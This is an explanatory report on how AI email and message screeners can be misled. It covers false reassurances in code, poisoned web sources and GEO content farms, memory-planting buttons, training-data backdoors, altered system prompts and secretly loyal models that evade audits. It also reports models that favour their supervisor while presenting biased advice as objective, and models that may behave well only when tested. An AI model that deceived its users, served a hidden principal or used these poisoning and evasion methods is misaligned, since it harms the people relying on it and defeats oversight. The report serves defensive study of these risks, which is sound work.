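The best evidence that this kind of attack can fail comes from code review. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, wrote 100 code samples, each with one security flaw, and had eight models review them with and without comments stating that a security team had already audited and approved the code. Some comments also told the reviewer not to flag the flaw. With the comments, the models' detection rates ranged from four percentage points lower to five points higher, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95 of the flaws without the comments and 94 with them.

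Thornton suggests that models resist manipulation better when they can verify the answer. A code reviewer can compare a comment with the code beside it, but the widower's assistant can't confirm from an email that a solicitor approved anything. Thornton also wrote the comments in advance and never revised them after a failure.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that false notes could mislead models even when the models could check the code themselves. They gave eleven model configurations notes from a code-analysis program, some of which they had falsified. A false assurance that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 points, compared with true notes about the same operations. A false alarm that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. This asymmetry helps an attacker,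 who wants the screener to accept a false assurance.

Whether the attacker can revise the message probably explains more of the disagreement. Liu and Gao describe work by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who hid 32 of 33 real flaws from automated reviewers by repeatedly refining the descriptions that accompany code changes. Blunt descriptions sometimes made the reviewers more suspicious. Thornton's result is good evidence that a fixed, checkable lie often fails, but little evidence of how an attacker who can keep rewriting would do.

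Liu and Gao also tested defences. Warnings in the model's instructions were unreliable, and the most promising one failed when they repeated the test on new code. They got better results by checking each note against the code in a separate call and then showing the reviewer which notes were false. That recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model, but the gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant. An email screener could check a sender's assurances one by one in the same way, but it would need evidence from outside the email.

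### Why injection detectors miss these attacks

Detectors built to catch hidden orders mostly can't catch false claims, because those claims contain no orders. DataSentinel, for example, gives a model an instruction, adds the suspect text and raises an alarm if the text diverts the model from the instruction. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, point out that a false claim doesn't divert the model, so it raises no alarm. They cite Thornton's result as a reminder that such claims don't always work.

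Other detectors are trained on examples of attacks, and some react mainly to alarming words. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on mildly worded orders hidden inside ordinary documents. Their average scores were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003, where 1 means a certain attack. A polite lie would give these detectors even less to react to. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that converting web pages to a simpler text format reduced detection by about 4 points for explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, and by 14 to 16 points for subtler attacks, such as those that try to override the user's preferences.

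This blind spot also affects estimates of how common persuasion is. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reported that attackers on real web pages replace the AI's instructions instead of using subtle persuasion. But the researchers found their cases by searching for signs of injection, which a page that used only persuasion would probably lack. In email, Bertiger and Wescott found that persuasion was more common than replacing instructions.

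A detector for manipulation itself would face a harder task, because honest charities also make claims, ask for money and tell sad stories. *BadScientist* asked models to identify fabricated papers, and one version using OpenAI's o3 caught 81.6% of them but also flagged 44.9% of the genuine ones.

A model's trained beliefs can also bias how it rates a message. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, asked AI judges to rate how persuasive arguments were. Bare assertions that matched the models' trained beliefs scored 6 or 7 out of 7, while well-made arguments for the other side scored 1 or 2, even when the instructions were to judge the rhetoric alone. A screener built on such a model might not warn about a skilful argument that contradicts those beliefs, because it would rate the argument as weak.

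## What happens when the sources a screener checks are false?

Poisoned sources can mislead a screener that looks things up, even if the email it is checking contains no tricks. Suppose the widower's assistant decides to check the charity. It runs a few searches, gets back titles and short extracts, opens some of the pages, takes notes and writes him a report. The planted pages only have to turn up in the search and look believable. The attacker can put them in place months before sending the email, and they can mislead any other assistant that finds them.

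### How an invented wristband got recommended

In March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV showed that false sources can mislead commercial chatbots. According to City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* (2026), an industry insider made up a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and typed its details into a program he had bought on a shopping site. The program was built for generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems will find and repeat it. It wrote more than a dozen articles, with fake user feedback and a rating that put the tracker first in its industry, and published two of them through accounts prepared in advance. Two hours later, the insider asked an AI model about the Apollo-9, and the model quoted the articles.

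That question was an easy test because there were no honest pages about the Apollo-9 to contradict the planted ones. Over the next three days, the insider published 11 more articles, including fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials. He then asked several major models to recommend a health bracelet, without naming a brand. Two models listed the Apollo-9 prominently, even though it was now competing with real products. City News Service did not say how many models he tried, so the success rate is unknown.

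China Media Project (2026) noted that the tracking wristband's supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". A model could have rejected those claims without searching. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported that a Chinese chatbot was still recommending the wristband in the week to 19 March.

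Companies already sell this. China Media Project reported prices of 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months of GEO services. One provider said it had served more than 200 clients in a year and promised a place in the top three on any AI platform. Its manager told reporters that the key was to build a chain of evidence, so that an AI comparing several sources would find that they agreed.

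In October, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced a search service that it said would filter out GEO manipulation. The commentator 寻空 (2026) pointed out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that the announcement does not mean the filter can recognise every manipulation.

### A few pages behind many answers

An attacker may not need to publish new pages, because AI systems often rely on pages that anyone can add to. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. A thorough screener would check a high-stakes email in much the same way.

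The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved came from sites where the public can post, mostly Reddit. On at least ten of the topics, each system retrieved the same public page for two or more questions. One system retrieved the same product-comparison video for 11 questions. An attacker who comments on such a page doesn't have to guess what a user will ask or what the AI will search for.

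To test this without polluting the real web, the researchers intercepted the search results. In this attack, which they call WARP, they picked a page that came up often and added about 13 words to its extract, recommending an invented product or business. The altered page came up in 57–76% of runs, depending on the system. When it did, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the invented name, or 22–37% of all reports. The attack still worked when the systems read whole Reddit threads with a planted passage at the end. The passage made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but 30–53% of the reports that drew on an altered thread mentioned the invented name.

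Some inventions were more believable than others. An invented roadside-assistance company got into 45–100% of the reports whose searches had returned the altered page, but an invented cryptocurrency never got into more than 30%. After an early draft of the paper came out, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements said people were already trying to manipulate AI answers there. The researchers then asked one of the systems 460 questions about supplements, and 46 of its reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

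All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the tests assumed that a planted comment would survive moderation. The researchers didn't attack commercial systems, because that would have meant posting false material online, but they did count those systems' citations. Sites where the public can post accounted for 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research, so a developer can evidently avoid most of these pages.

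But avoiding these sites also means losing first-hand accounts. When the researchers blocked the sites, scores for report quality barely fell, but the researchers warned that the scores were insensitive to this loss. Complaints on a forum may be the best evidence of whether a company cheats its customers. Filtering out suspicious text doesn't work well either. The planted text was more fluent than genuine posts, so a filter that looked for garbled writing would have removed the genuine posts first.

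### One false document is often enough

A second study tested much newer models, which did no better. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, took 100 research tasks, had a language model invent a false conclusion for each, then checked against authoritative sources that each conclusion was false. One was that a chemistry program had gained a feature that solved a known modelling problem and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. The language model wrote papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts supporting each conclusion, and attributed them to institutions of high, medium or low apparent authority. After filtering, the team had 5,933 misleading documents, none of which contained instructions to the AI.

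The team added these documents to the search results of two open research frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. A report counted as misled only if it stated the false conclusion as its own. No reports were misled without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% were with one. Adding more made little difference, with 61.0% misled by three documents and 58.3% by five.

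The team then varied one thing at a time, using up to three documents per run:

| What varied | Share of reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| When the documents arrived | First search 40.5%, later searches 44.2%, just before writing 85.5% |
| Apparent authority of the institution | High 61.0%, medium 57.7%, low 46.2% |
| Style | Research paper 61.0%, blog 53.0%, news article 44.0%, social media post 37.5% |
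| Place in the search results | Top 66.2%, spread out 65.5%, bottom 64.5% |

The timing of the false document mattered most. An agent that reads it early may later read something that contradicts it, but an agent that reads it last won't. This is a problem for screeners that do one quick search and then write a verdict, because they read everything just before writing.

Looking like a research paper helped a document more than coming from a prestigious institution did. Neither is hard to fake, since a language model can write in any style and an attacker can make up an institute.

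Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. It adopted only 8% of the conclusions that came from obscure, low-authority institutions. The team couldn't alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents as local files, which Gemini may give more weight than web pages.

The models running these agents could identify the documents as false. While building the collection, the team had asked five models with web search to judge each document directly, and kept only those that all five judged false. The three models that ran the agents were among those five. The same model could therefore reject a document when asked about it, then accept its conclusion after finding it during research.

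The team rewrote or dropped any document that a verifier believed, so the unanimous verdicts aren't evidence that models are generally good at spotting fakes. The verifiers probably also had an easier search, because the team never published the documents, so no other planted copies could turn up as confirmation. Even so, the agents failed largely because they used the documents as material for the report without judging whether each one was true.

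Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow, where 60–76% of reports had adopted the false conclusion. When they told the agent to treat everything as unverified until reliable evidence supported it, the range fell to 37–57%. When a second agent checked the finished report claim by claim, it fell to 20–58%. With both defences the range was 15–62%, and the weakest of the three models did worse than with either defence alone. The second agent searched the same poisoned results as the first, so it could find the planted documents again and take them as confirmation. The researchers recommend, but didn't test, checking evidence as it enters the agent's notes, which is closer to what the five verifiers did.

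### False sources that seem to agree

Planted evidence can also come with its own apparent support, as the Apollo-9 articles did. Bi, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such support in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026). In their benchmark, HAE-GEO, they gave ten AI agents 120 shopping questions and a closed collection of 72,039 real web pages and 770 planted pages promoting made-up brands.

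They ran the test at three levels, keeping the brands, the false claims and the number of planted pages the same. At the first level, the typical planted page was a personal or community post that simply made the claim. At the second, the claim was part of an ordinary-looking buying guide, ranking or review. At the third, the page added ratings, certificates, reports and customer feedback that seemed to confirm it. Each agent took the test once with ordinary instructions and once with a warning about poisoned content.

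The table shows results for five of the agents at the first and third levels. Each figure is the percentage of runs in which the agent recommended the made-up brand, even weakly, counting only runs in which it had seen the brand.

| Agent | Bare claim | Apparent confirmation | Bare claim, agent warned | Apparent confirmation, agent warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
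| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 23.4% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 46.8% |

Apparent confirmation made most of the ten agents easier to fool. The warning helped Claude and Kimi a good deal but barely helped GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning also increased agents' token use by about a quarter on average, which matters for a screener that runs on every email.

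Bi and colleagues also recorded whether the agents checked the brand, counting a run only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker hadn't planted. About 2% of runs met that standard with ordinary instructions and 17% with the warning. The warned agents checked equally often at all three levels, but their checks protected them less when the false evidence looked better. The share of answers recommending the brand rose from 28.6% at the first level to 38.6% at the third.

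The researchers conclude that extra checking rarely led to recovery, meaning that an agent first accepts the brand, then checks it and drops it. Their figures suggest that the main problem was that agents seldom checked a brand they had already accepted. They did so in only 23 of the warned runs, but they dropped the brand in 17 of those. These are too few cases to tell whether good-looking evidence makes a late check less effective.

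An agent that does check may also find nothing useful, because nobody writes a page to say that a made-up brand doesn't exist. The agent has to notice that independent sources never mention the brand and count that against it.

More encouragingly, both models tested were less likely to recommend the brand when they could search repeatedly than when they had to answer after one search. Letting the models reason at length before acting also helped. With ordinary instructions, it cut Qwen3.8-27B's recommendation rate from 50.3% to 34.2% and Kimi K3's from 47.8% to 38.1%.

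### Claims a screener has no way to check

Whether a false claim gets through depends largely on what the AI can set against it. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, studied AI security agents, which read public write-ups of software flaws to work out how to test a system. The researchers wrote realistic write-ups around a false claim, for example that some built-in protection made a flaw impossible to exploit. They use the term "verification boundary" for the line between claims that an agent can challenge and claims that it can't, and they sort claims into three levels:

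- The agent can refute some claims from the material in front of it, such as the program's source code. It reliably rejected these.
- It can refute others only from what it learned in training. Newer models rejected some of these claims that older models had accepted.
- The rest depend on how outside software behaves when it runs, which the agent can't see in the code and doesn't know from training. Every model tested accepted these.

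The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a false claim about each of 11 real software flaws. The model rejected the claims about the three well-known flaws. The other eight flaws had become public after its training data ended, and it accepted the claims about seven of them. It rejected the eighth claim, about the database program Redis, because it happened to know the relevant details. An earlier model had accepted that claim.

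The three levels fit these results neatly partly because the researchers assigned them after seeing which claims the models accepted. But the contrast between well-known and recent flaws doesn't depend on the levels, and it is stark even with only 11 cases.

Telling the agent to separate verifiable claims from unverifiable ones cut acceptance from 100% to about zero on five test problems, but in those problems the agent could fall back on the source code. Retrieving several sources also helped when one of them was correct, though neither measure can supply evidence that doesn't exist yet.

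The widower's assistant could probably catch a false statement about inheritance tax from its training alone, but that training wouldn't show whether a small charity spent last year's donations as its website states. Nor would it cover many of the claims a fraudster needs people to believe, because they concern a new company, a changed bank account or a person nobody has written about. An official register of charities would help, since an attacker can't add to it as easily as to a forum. Without one, the assistant could report that it had found no independent evidence, but it would have to report the same about many honest small charities.

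### Do state-run sites shape chatbot answers?

Governments can plant false sources on a much larger scale. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. Meduza (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, believes the network is really aimed at AI chatbots. One of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the claims in 33% of their answers. The network may also be trying to get its claims into training data, a separate problem covered in the next section.

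Sceptics think chatbots repeat the network's claims mostly when hardly anyone else has written about the subject, a gap that researchers call a data void. On this view, chatbots do much better when there is good reporting to draw on.

The largest audit so far supports the sceptics. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five leading models 6,000 questions about Ukraine and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions. The models sometimes cited the Pravda network, but they cited reliable news sources far more often. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem because they asked too few questions.

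The Global Disinformation Index, which monitors online disinformation, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* in October 2026. For the report, researchers questioned Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only about subjects that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Both models repeated the contested claim in about 70% of their answers.

The models differed in how they treated the claims they repeated. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about a fifth and a third of all their answers, respectively. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in only 20%. Mistral was also inconsistent. GDI asked it eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim GDI considers false. Some answers stated that Russia had taken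 it, and at least one stated that there was no evidence of this.

A study by the think tank Demos falls between these two audits. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reported in July that Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one in six answers backed the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their source, and 52% rebutted them.

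These figures conflict less than they seem to. Greene and Shapiro counted answers that agreed with Kremlin narratives about a heavily reported war, while GDI counted any repetition of claims it had chosen because they lacked coverage. Together, the audits favour the gap-filling view but don't prove it, because GDI asked no matching questions about well-covered subjects.

They also don't show how much the planted sites change the answers. Measuring that would require comparing answers with and without the sites, and GDI ran only a small test of this kind. When it gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), probably because other pages had carried the same claim. Blocking known propaganda sites may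 therefore do little once a claim has spread, and several screeners that search the same web could all make the same mistake.

Even if the sceptics are right, that is less reassuring for a screener than for a chatbot that answers general questions, because a persuader chooses the message's subject. They can pick one that almost nobody has covered, or invent one, as the insider did with the Apollo-9, and publish the only pages about it. GDI's results are probably a better guide than Greene and Shapiro's to how a screener would do against someone who had prepared the sources in advance.

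## What if the screener's memory, training or instructions have been altered?

An order injected into one email normally affects only how the assistant handles that email, but a change to the assistant's memory, training or standing instructions affects how it handles later messages too. The widower's assistant might treat the charity as a trusted source before the woman writes to him. Changing the memory takes the least access, because the attacker may only need the widower to click a link.

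### Buttons that plant a memory

Many assistants save facts about their users, such as how they like their letters worded, and use them in later conversations. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were using this feature to promote themselves. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

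Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that add such buttons to a website, so a company needs little technical skill to try it.

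These figures count attempts, and Microsoft gave no success rate. The effect varied between assistants and changed over time as developers added protections. In several cases, previously reported behaviour no longer occurred.

Training a model to ignore outsiders' orders helps little here, because the company's instruction arrives as the user's own request. The assistant would have to work out from the wording that the user probably didn't mean it, which is difficult because people also have good reasons to tell an assistant which sources they trust.

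A planted memory could also make poisoned sources more effective. Microsoft warned that an assistant that trusts a website may also trust comments strangers leave there. If the widower once clicked such a button on the charity's website, his assistant might later give too much weight to a glowing testimonial on the same site. He would have little reason to connect its advice with a click he made weeks earlier.

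### Backdoors in training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model. The model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. A backdoored screener could judge thousands of emails correctly and still pass any scam that contained the trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that it takes about the same number of documents to poison a large model as a small one. Earlier research assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.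 The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Gibberish output is easy to measure, but it wouldn't help someone who wants a scam to look honest. The team also poisoned a later stage of training so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger appeared. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. However, the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage would survive a developer's later safety training. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The results show that planting a backdoor takes little data, but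 they are weaker evidence that the backdoor would remain in a finished commercial model.

Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied a case closer to a screener's. They found that about 32 poisoned examples could put a backdoor in an AI safety filter, whether it was trained on 8,000 examples or 33,000, sometimes with little loss of performance against other attacks. They concluded that an insider with access to the training data could probably do this unnoticed, although human testers might have found weaknesses that the team's fixed tests missed.

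Outsiders can plant text in the data that developers collect from the web. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this alone in 2025, by placing text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way past the model's safety rules. Making a model misjudge particular messages would be a different task, but an attacker could plant the data in the same way.

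### Looking for the trigger

A defender who worked out the trigger could search incoming mail for it. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports results from a 2023 competition in which contestants had to find the phrases that triggered a backdoored model's malicious outputs. They had full access to the model and knew what those outputs were.

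Maloyan's best method found substitute triggers whose outputs scored 0.987 for similarity to the malicious ones, where 1 is an exact match. But the substitutes themselves scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, barely above the 0.14 that random guesses scored through chance overlaps in wording. A defender who blocked the substitutes would still let the attacker's emails through.

The model had only 1.4 billion parameters. Maloyan expects the gap to widen in larger models but has not tested this. A defender checking a screener would also have less information than the contestants did. A backdoored screener's malicious output may be a verdict of "harmless", which it correctly gives to most of the mail it reads. A search could find many phrases that change the verdict on a scam, and some would work on a screener that nobody had tampered with.

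Another approach is to check whether the screener's reasons fit the message. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, asked backdoored models to give a short reason with each verdict, then measured how closely the reason's wording matched the text. When a trigger has determined the verdict, the reason tends to have less to do with what the message says. They tested the method on two models of about seven billion parameters that classified film reviews, news stories, questions and abusive comments. With false alarms limited to 5%, it missed fewer attacks than any other detector they compared.

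It did less well when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing reasons. Liu and Zou then had the model quote its evidence and judge the quotations separately from the rest of the text. This recovered some, but not all, of the lost accuracy. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in an inbox, since someone who gets 100 honest emails a day would have to review about five of them.

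### Changing the instructions for everyone

The company that runs an assistant can change its behaviour without a backdoor by rewriting its standing instructions. The new instructions can reach every user at once. An employee with the right access may be able to do the same without permission.

In May 2025, someone altered the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. According to xAI's account, published by VentureBeat, the unauthorised change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. It bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from altering them without review, and have a team monitor the chatbot's answers around the clock. The company did not say who had made the change.

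After an unauthorized modification, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about unrelated subjects, such as business software. This was so odd that users noticed quickly. An earlier change was closer to what someone attacking a screener would want. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that in February 2025 Grok had briefly censored sources that discussed Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the instructions. Users would have little reason to suspect such a change, because an answer that leaves out a few sources looks much like any other.

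Publishing the instructions helps only if the public version matches the one in use. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed a directive from Grok's instructions in July 2025, after Grok produced antisemitic replies. xAI later blamed the episode partly on a line telling Grok not to worry about offending people. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line did not appear in the history of xAI's published instructions. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically instead of by hand.

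A sponsor could also pay an operator to change its screener's instructions. If the operator told the screener to be slightly more lenient towards charities that advertised with the company, the widower would probably never know. No single verdict would look strange, and the operator could describe the change as a way to reduce false alarms.

An AI may favour the person it works for without being told to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models that reported to a supervisor inside a company. The reporting relationship alone biased their recommendations towards the supervisor's personal interests, and the models often presented these recommendations as objective business advice. An employee whose email passes through a company's screener might therefore want to know whom the screener reports to, especially when the email concerns a dispute with that person.

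### Hidden loyalties

A model can also have what researchers usually call a secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. This actor, the principal, might be a government, a company or one of the developer's own executives. Unlike a simple backdoor, which produces a fixed response to a fixed trigger, a secretly loyal model may recognise many situations in which it could help its principal and choose how to do so.

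Such behaviour can appear without anyone intending it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes how users found in July 2025 that Grok 4 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to what the model had learned about its own origins.

Banerjee and Aarne judged in June 2026 that models were not yet capable of the most sophisticated form, in which a model schemes for its principal across many situations without a trigger. But a screener wouldn't need to scheme, because it reads whatever arrives and could serve its principal just by being lenient with the principal's messages and harsh with a rival's.

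In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a limited secret loyalty into three sizes of a Qwen model to see whether auditors could find it. They trained the models to encourage users towards extreme, harmful acts that would help one particular politician, but only if the user already held extreme views favouring that politician. Each model did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

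The auditors questioned the model but didn't look inside it. When they didn't know which politician to ask about, none of their five questioning techniques found the loyalty, even if they knew what kind of conversation would bring it out. Once they knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model, and most of the others did worse. An automated auditing agent that wasn't given the name also failed to tell the loyal models from ordinary ones.

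Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but finding a single poisoned conversation could be enough to start an investigation.

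This success may not carry over to backdoors that need far less poisoned data. At the proportions that Souly and colleagues used, a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly contain no poisoned ones, so a developer would have to screen the whole collection. Lamerton and Roger also warned that attackers may be able to write training data that looks innocent to any reader. But the flexible loyalty they instilled in a model took about 60,000 training conversations, while a simple backdoor in the same model took fewer than 1,000. Such a loyalty may therefore be more practical for an insider than for someone planting pages on the web.

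### Why ordinary tests can miss the change

The three kinds of alteration differ in how many people they affect and how easily a user could discover them.

| What the attacker changes | Who it affects | How long it lasts | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Usually one user | Until someone deletes the entry or it stops having an effect | The entry, in most assistants' settings |
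| Training, to add a backdoor or hidden loyalty | Everyone who uses the model, including through other companies' products | Until the developer removes it or replaces the model, though later training may weaken it | Normally nothing except the verdicts |
| Standing instructions | Everyone who uses that version of the product | Until the operator changes them again | Whatever the operator publishes |

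A planted memory is the easiest for a user to remove, but Microsoft pointed out that many users wouldn't know how to check for one. The operator can easily reverse a changed instruction, but that doesn't help if the operator is the attacker. A backdoor can reach many users and is hard to notice, but the attacker has to get the data into training, and the effect may not last.

Suppose a reviewer tests a screener on 10,000 ordinary emails and it makes no serious mistakes. If its true failure rate on such emails were 0.03%, the chance of a perfect result would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. The reviewer can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than three in 10,000 emails like those in the test. But the calculation doesn't apply to emails that differ from them in a way the attacker has chosen, so a backdoored screener could get a perfect score and still let through every email that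 contained the trigger.

This test misses a planted memory because the reviewer's account doesn't contain it. The reviewer could run the same model under the same instructions and correctly find nothing wrong, while the widower's copy kept treating the charity as trustworthy. Testing his account would help only if some of the test messages concerned the charity or cited its website.

A test in March can't detect a change made to the screener's instructions in May, and repeating the test may miss a change that affects only certain senders or topics. Grok's February instructions affected answers about Musk and Trump, so a test made up of questions about cooking would not have exposed them.

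Hidden loyalties are harder still, because the reviewer has to guess whom the screener favours and when. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing many possible principals in situations where their interests are at stake, and comparing each with a matched control. For example, a reviewer could send the screener the same appeal in the names of two similar charities and compare the verdicts. The number of combinations grows quickly. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 automated audits for each combination they tested. At that rate, checking 1,000 possible principals in 50 situations would take a million audits. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

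## What does a compromised screener do to the person who trusts it?

A compromised screener can pass manipulative messages to a reader who has stopped looking for them. It can also withhold or discredit honest messages, and persuade the reader through its own summaries and advice. Whether the reader would be better off without it depends on how often the screener fails and how much less carefully the reader reads what it passes.

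### When a screener is worse than none

Suppose one message in ten is manipulative. Someone with no screener accepts (believes or acts on) 30% of the manipulative messages, or 3% of all the messages they get. A screener blocks some of the manipulative messages, but its user is less wary of any message that passes and accepts 80% of the manipulative ones that get through.

| Evasion rate | Accepted manipulation, as a share of all messages |
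|---|---|
| No screener | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 37.5% | 3.0% |
| 80% | 6.4% |

The screener does net harm once the evasion rate exceeds 0.30/0.80, or 37.5%. A screener that stops 60% of manipulative messages would therefore leave its user slightly worse off than having no screener. The share of messages that are manipulative cancels out, so the break-even point is the same for someone who gets one scam a year and someone who gets ten a day.

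The reader's trust in the screener may have been reasonable at first. If 10% of incoming messages are manipulative, and the screener passes 95% of honest messages and 10% of manipulative ones, only about 1.2% of the messages it passes are manipulative. If an attacker gets the screener to pass 80% of manipulative messages, that share rises to about 8.6%. A passed message is still a little safer than an unscreened one, but the reader treats it as if the risk were still 1.2%.

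The break-even point also depends on how well a person resists manipulation without a screener. Someone who would accept 60% of manipulative messages unaided benefits from a screener as long as its evasion rate is below 75%. A screener that protects someone who is easily manipulated might therefore make a warier person less safe.

The model's biggest weakness is that it uses one average evasion rate for all attackers. Suppose one manipulative message in twenty comes from an attacker who can always evade the screener, and the screener lets through 10% of the others. The overall evasion rate is 14.5%, so the screener is well worth having on average. But with the screener in place, that attacker succeeds with 80% of messages instead of 30%.

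The model also treats every accepted message as equally harmful, although rewriting a will matters far more than subscribing to a newsletter. It leaves out honest messages, which a screener may wrongly block or help its user trust. It keeps the reader's trust fixed, though one bad experience might make them more careful. It also assumes that the screener blocks what it catches. If the screener only flags those messages and people still accept 10% of them, the break-even point falls to about 29%.

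### How much people relax

The 30% and 80% figures are invented, but a Microsoft experiment measured something similar. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts judge emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw verdicts and short explanations from Microsoft's AI product. The product had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by labelling phishing emails harmless and attaching a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the false verdict missed the phishing 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts without the AI.

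If the AI had blocked everything it caught, these figures would put the break-even point at 17/46, or 37% (the closeness to 37.5% is a coincidence). But the analysts also missed 12% of the phishing that the AI correctly flagged, and including those misses lowers the break-even point to about 15%. That estimate is rough, because analysts without the AI missed 18% of the same kind of email, and the difference could be due to chance.

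Bono had told the analysts that the AI's "not malicious" verdicts were right 95% of the time, so they had good reason to trust those verdicts. The AI group's queue was also sorted, which put the mislabelled email among 19 harmless ones and may have made it easier to miss. The same trust helped analysts recognize harmless emails. They correctly cleared 86% of them with the AI's help and 65% without it.

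In normal use, analysts never see the emails that this product judges harmless. Bono argues that they would mostly agree with the AI anyway and that their time is better spent elsewhere. That makes sense when the AI's errors are accidental, but an attacker who can trick the AI into judging an email harmless also avoids review by an analyst.

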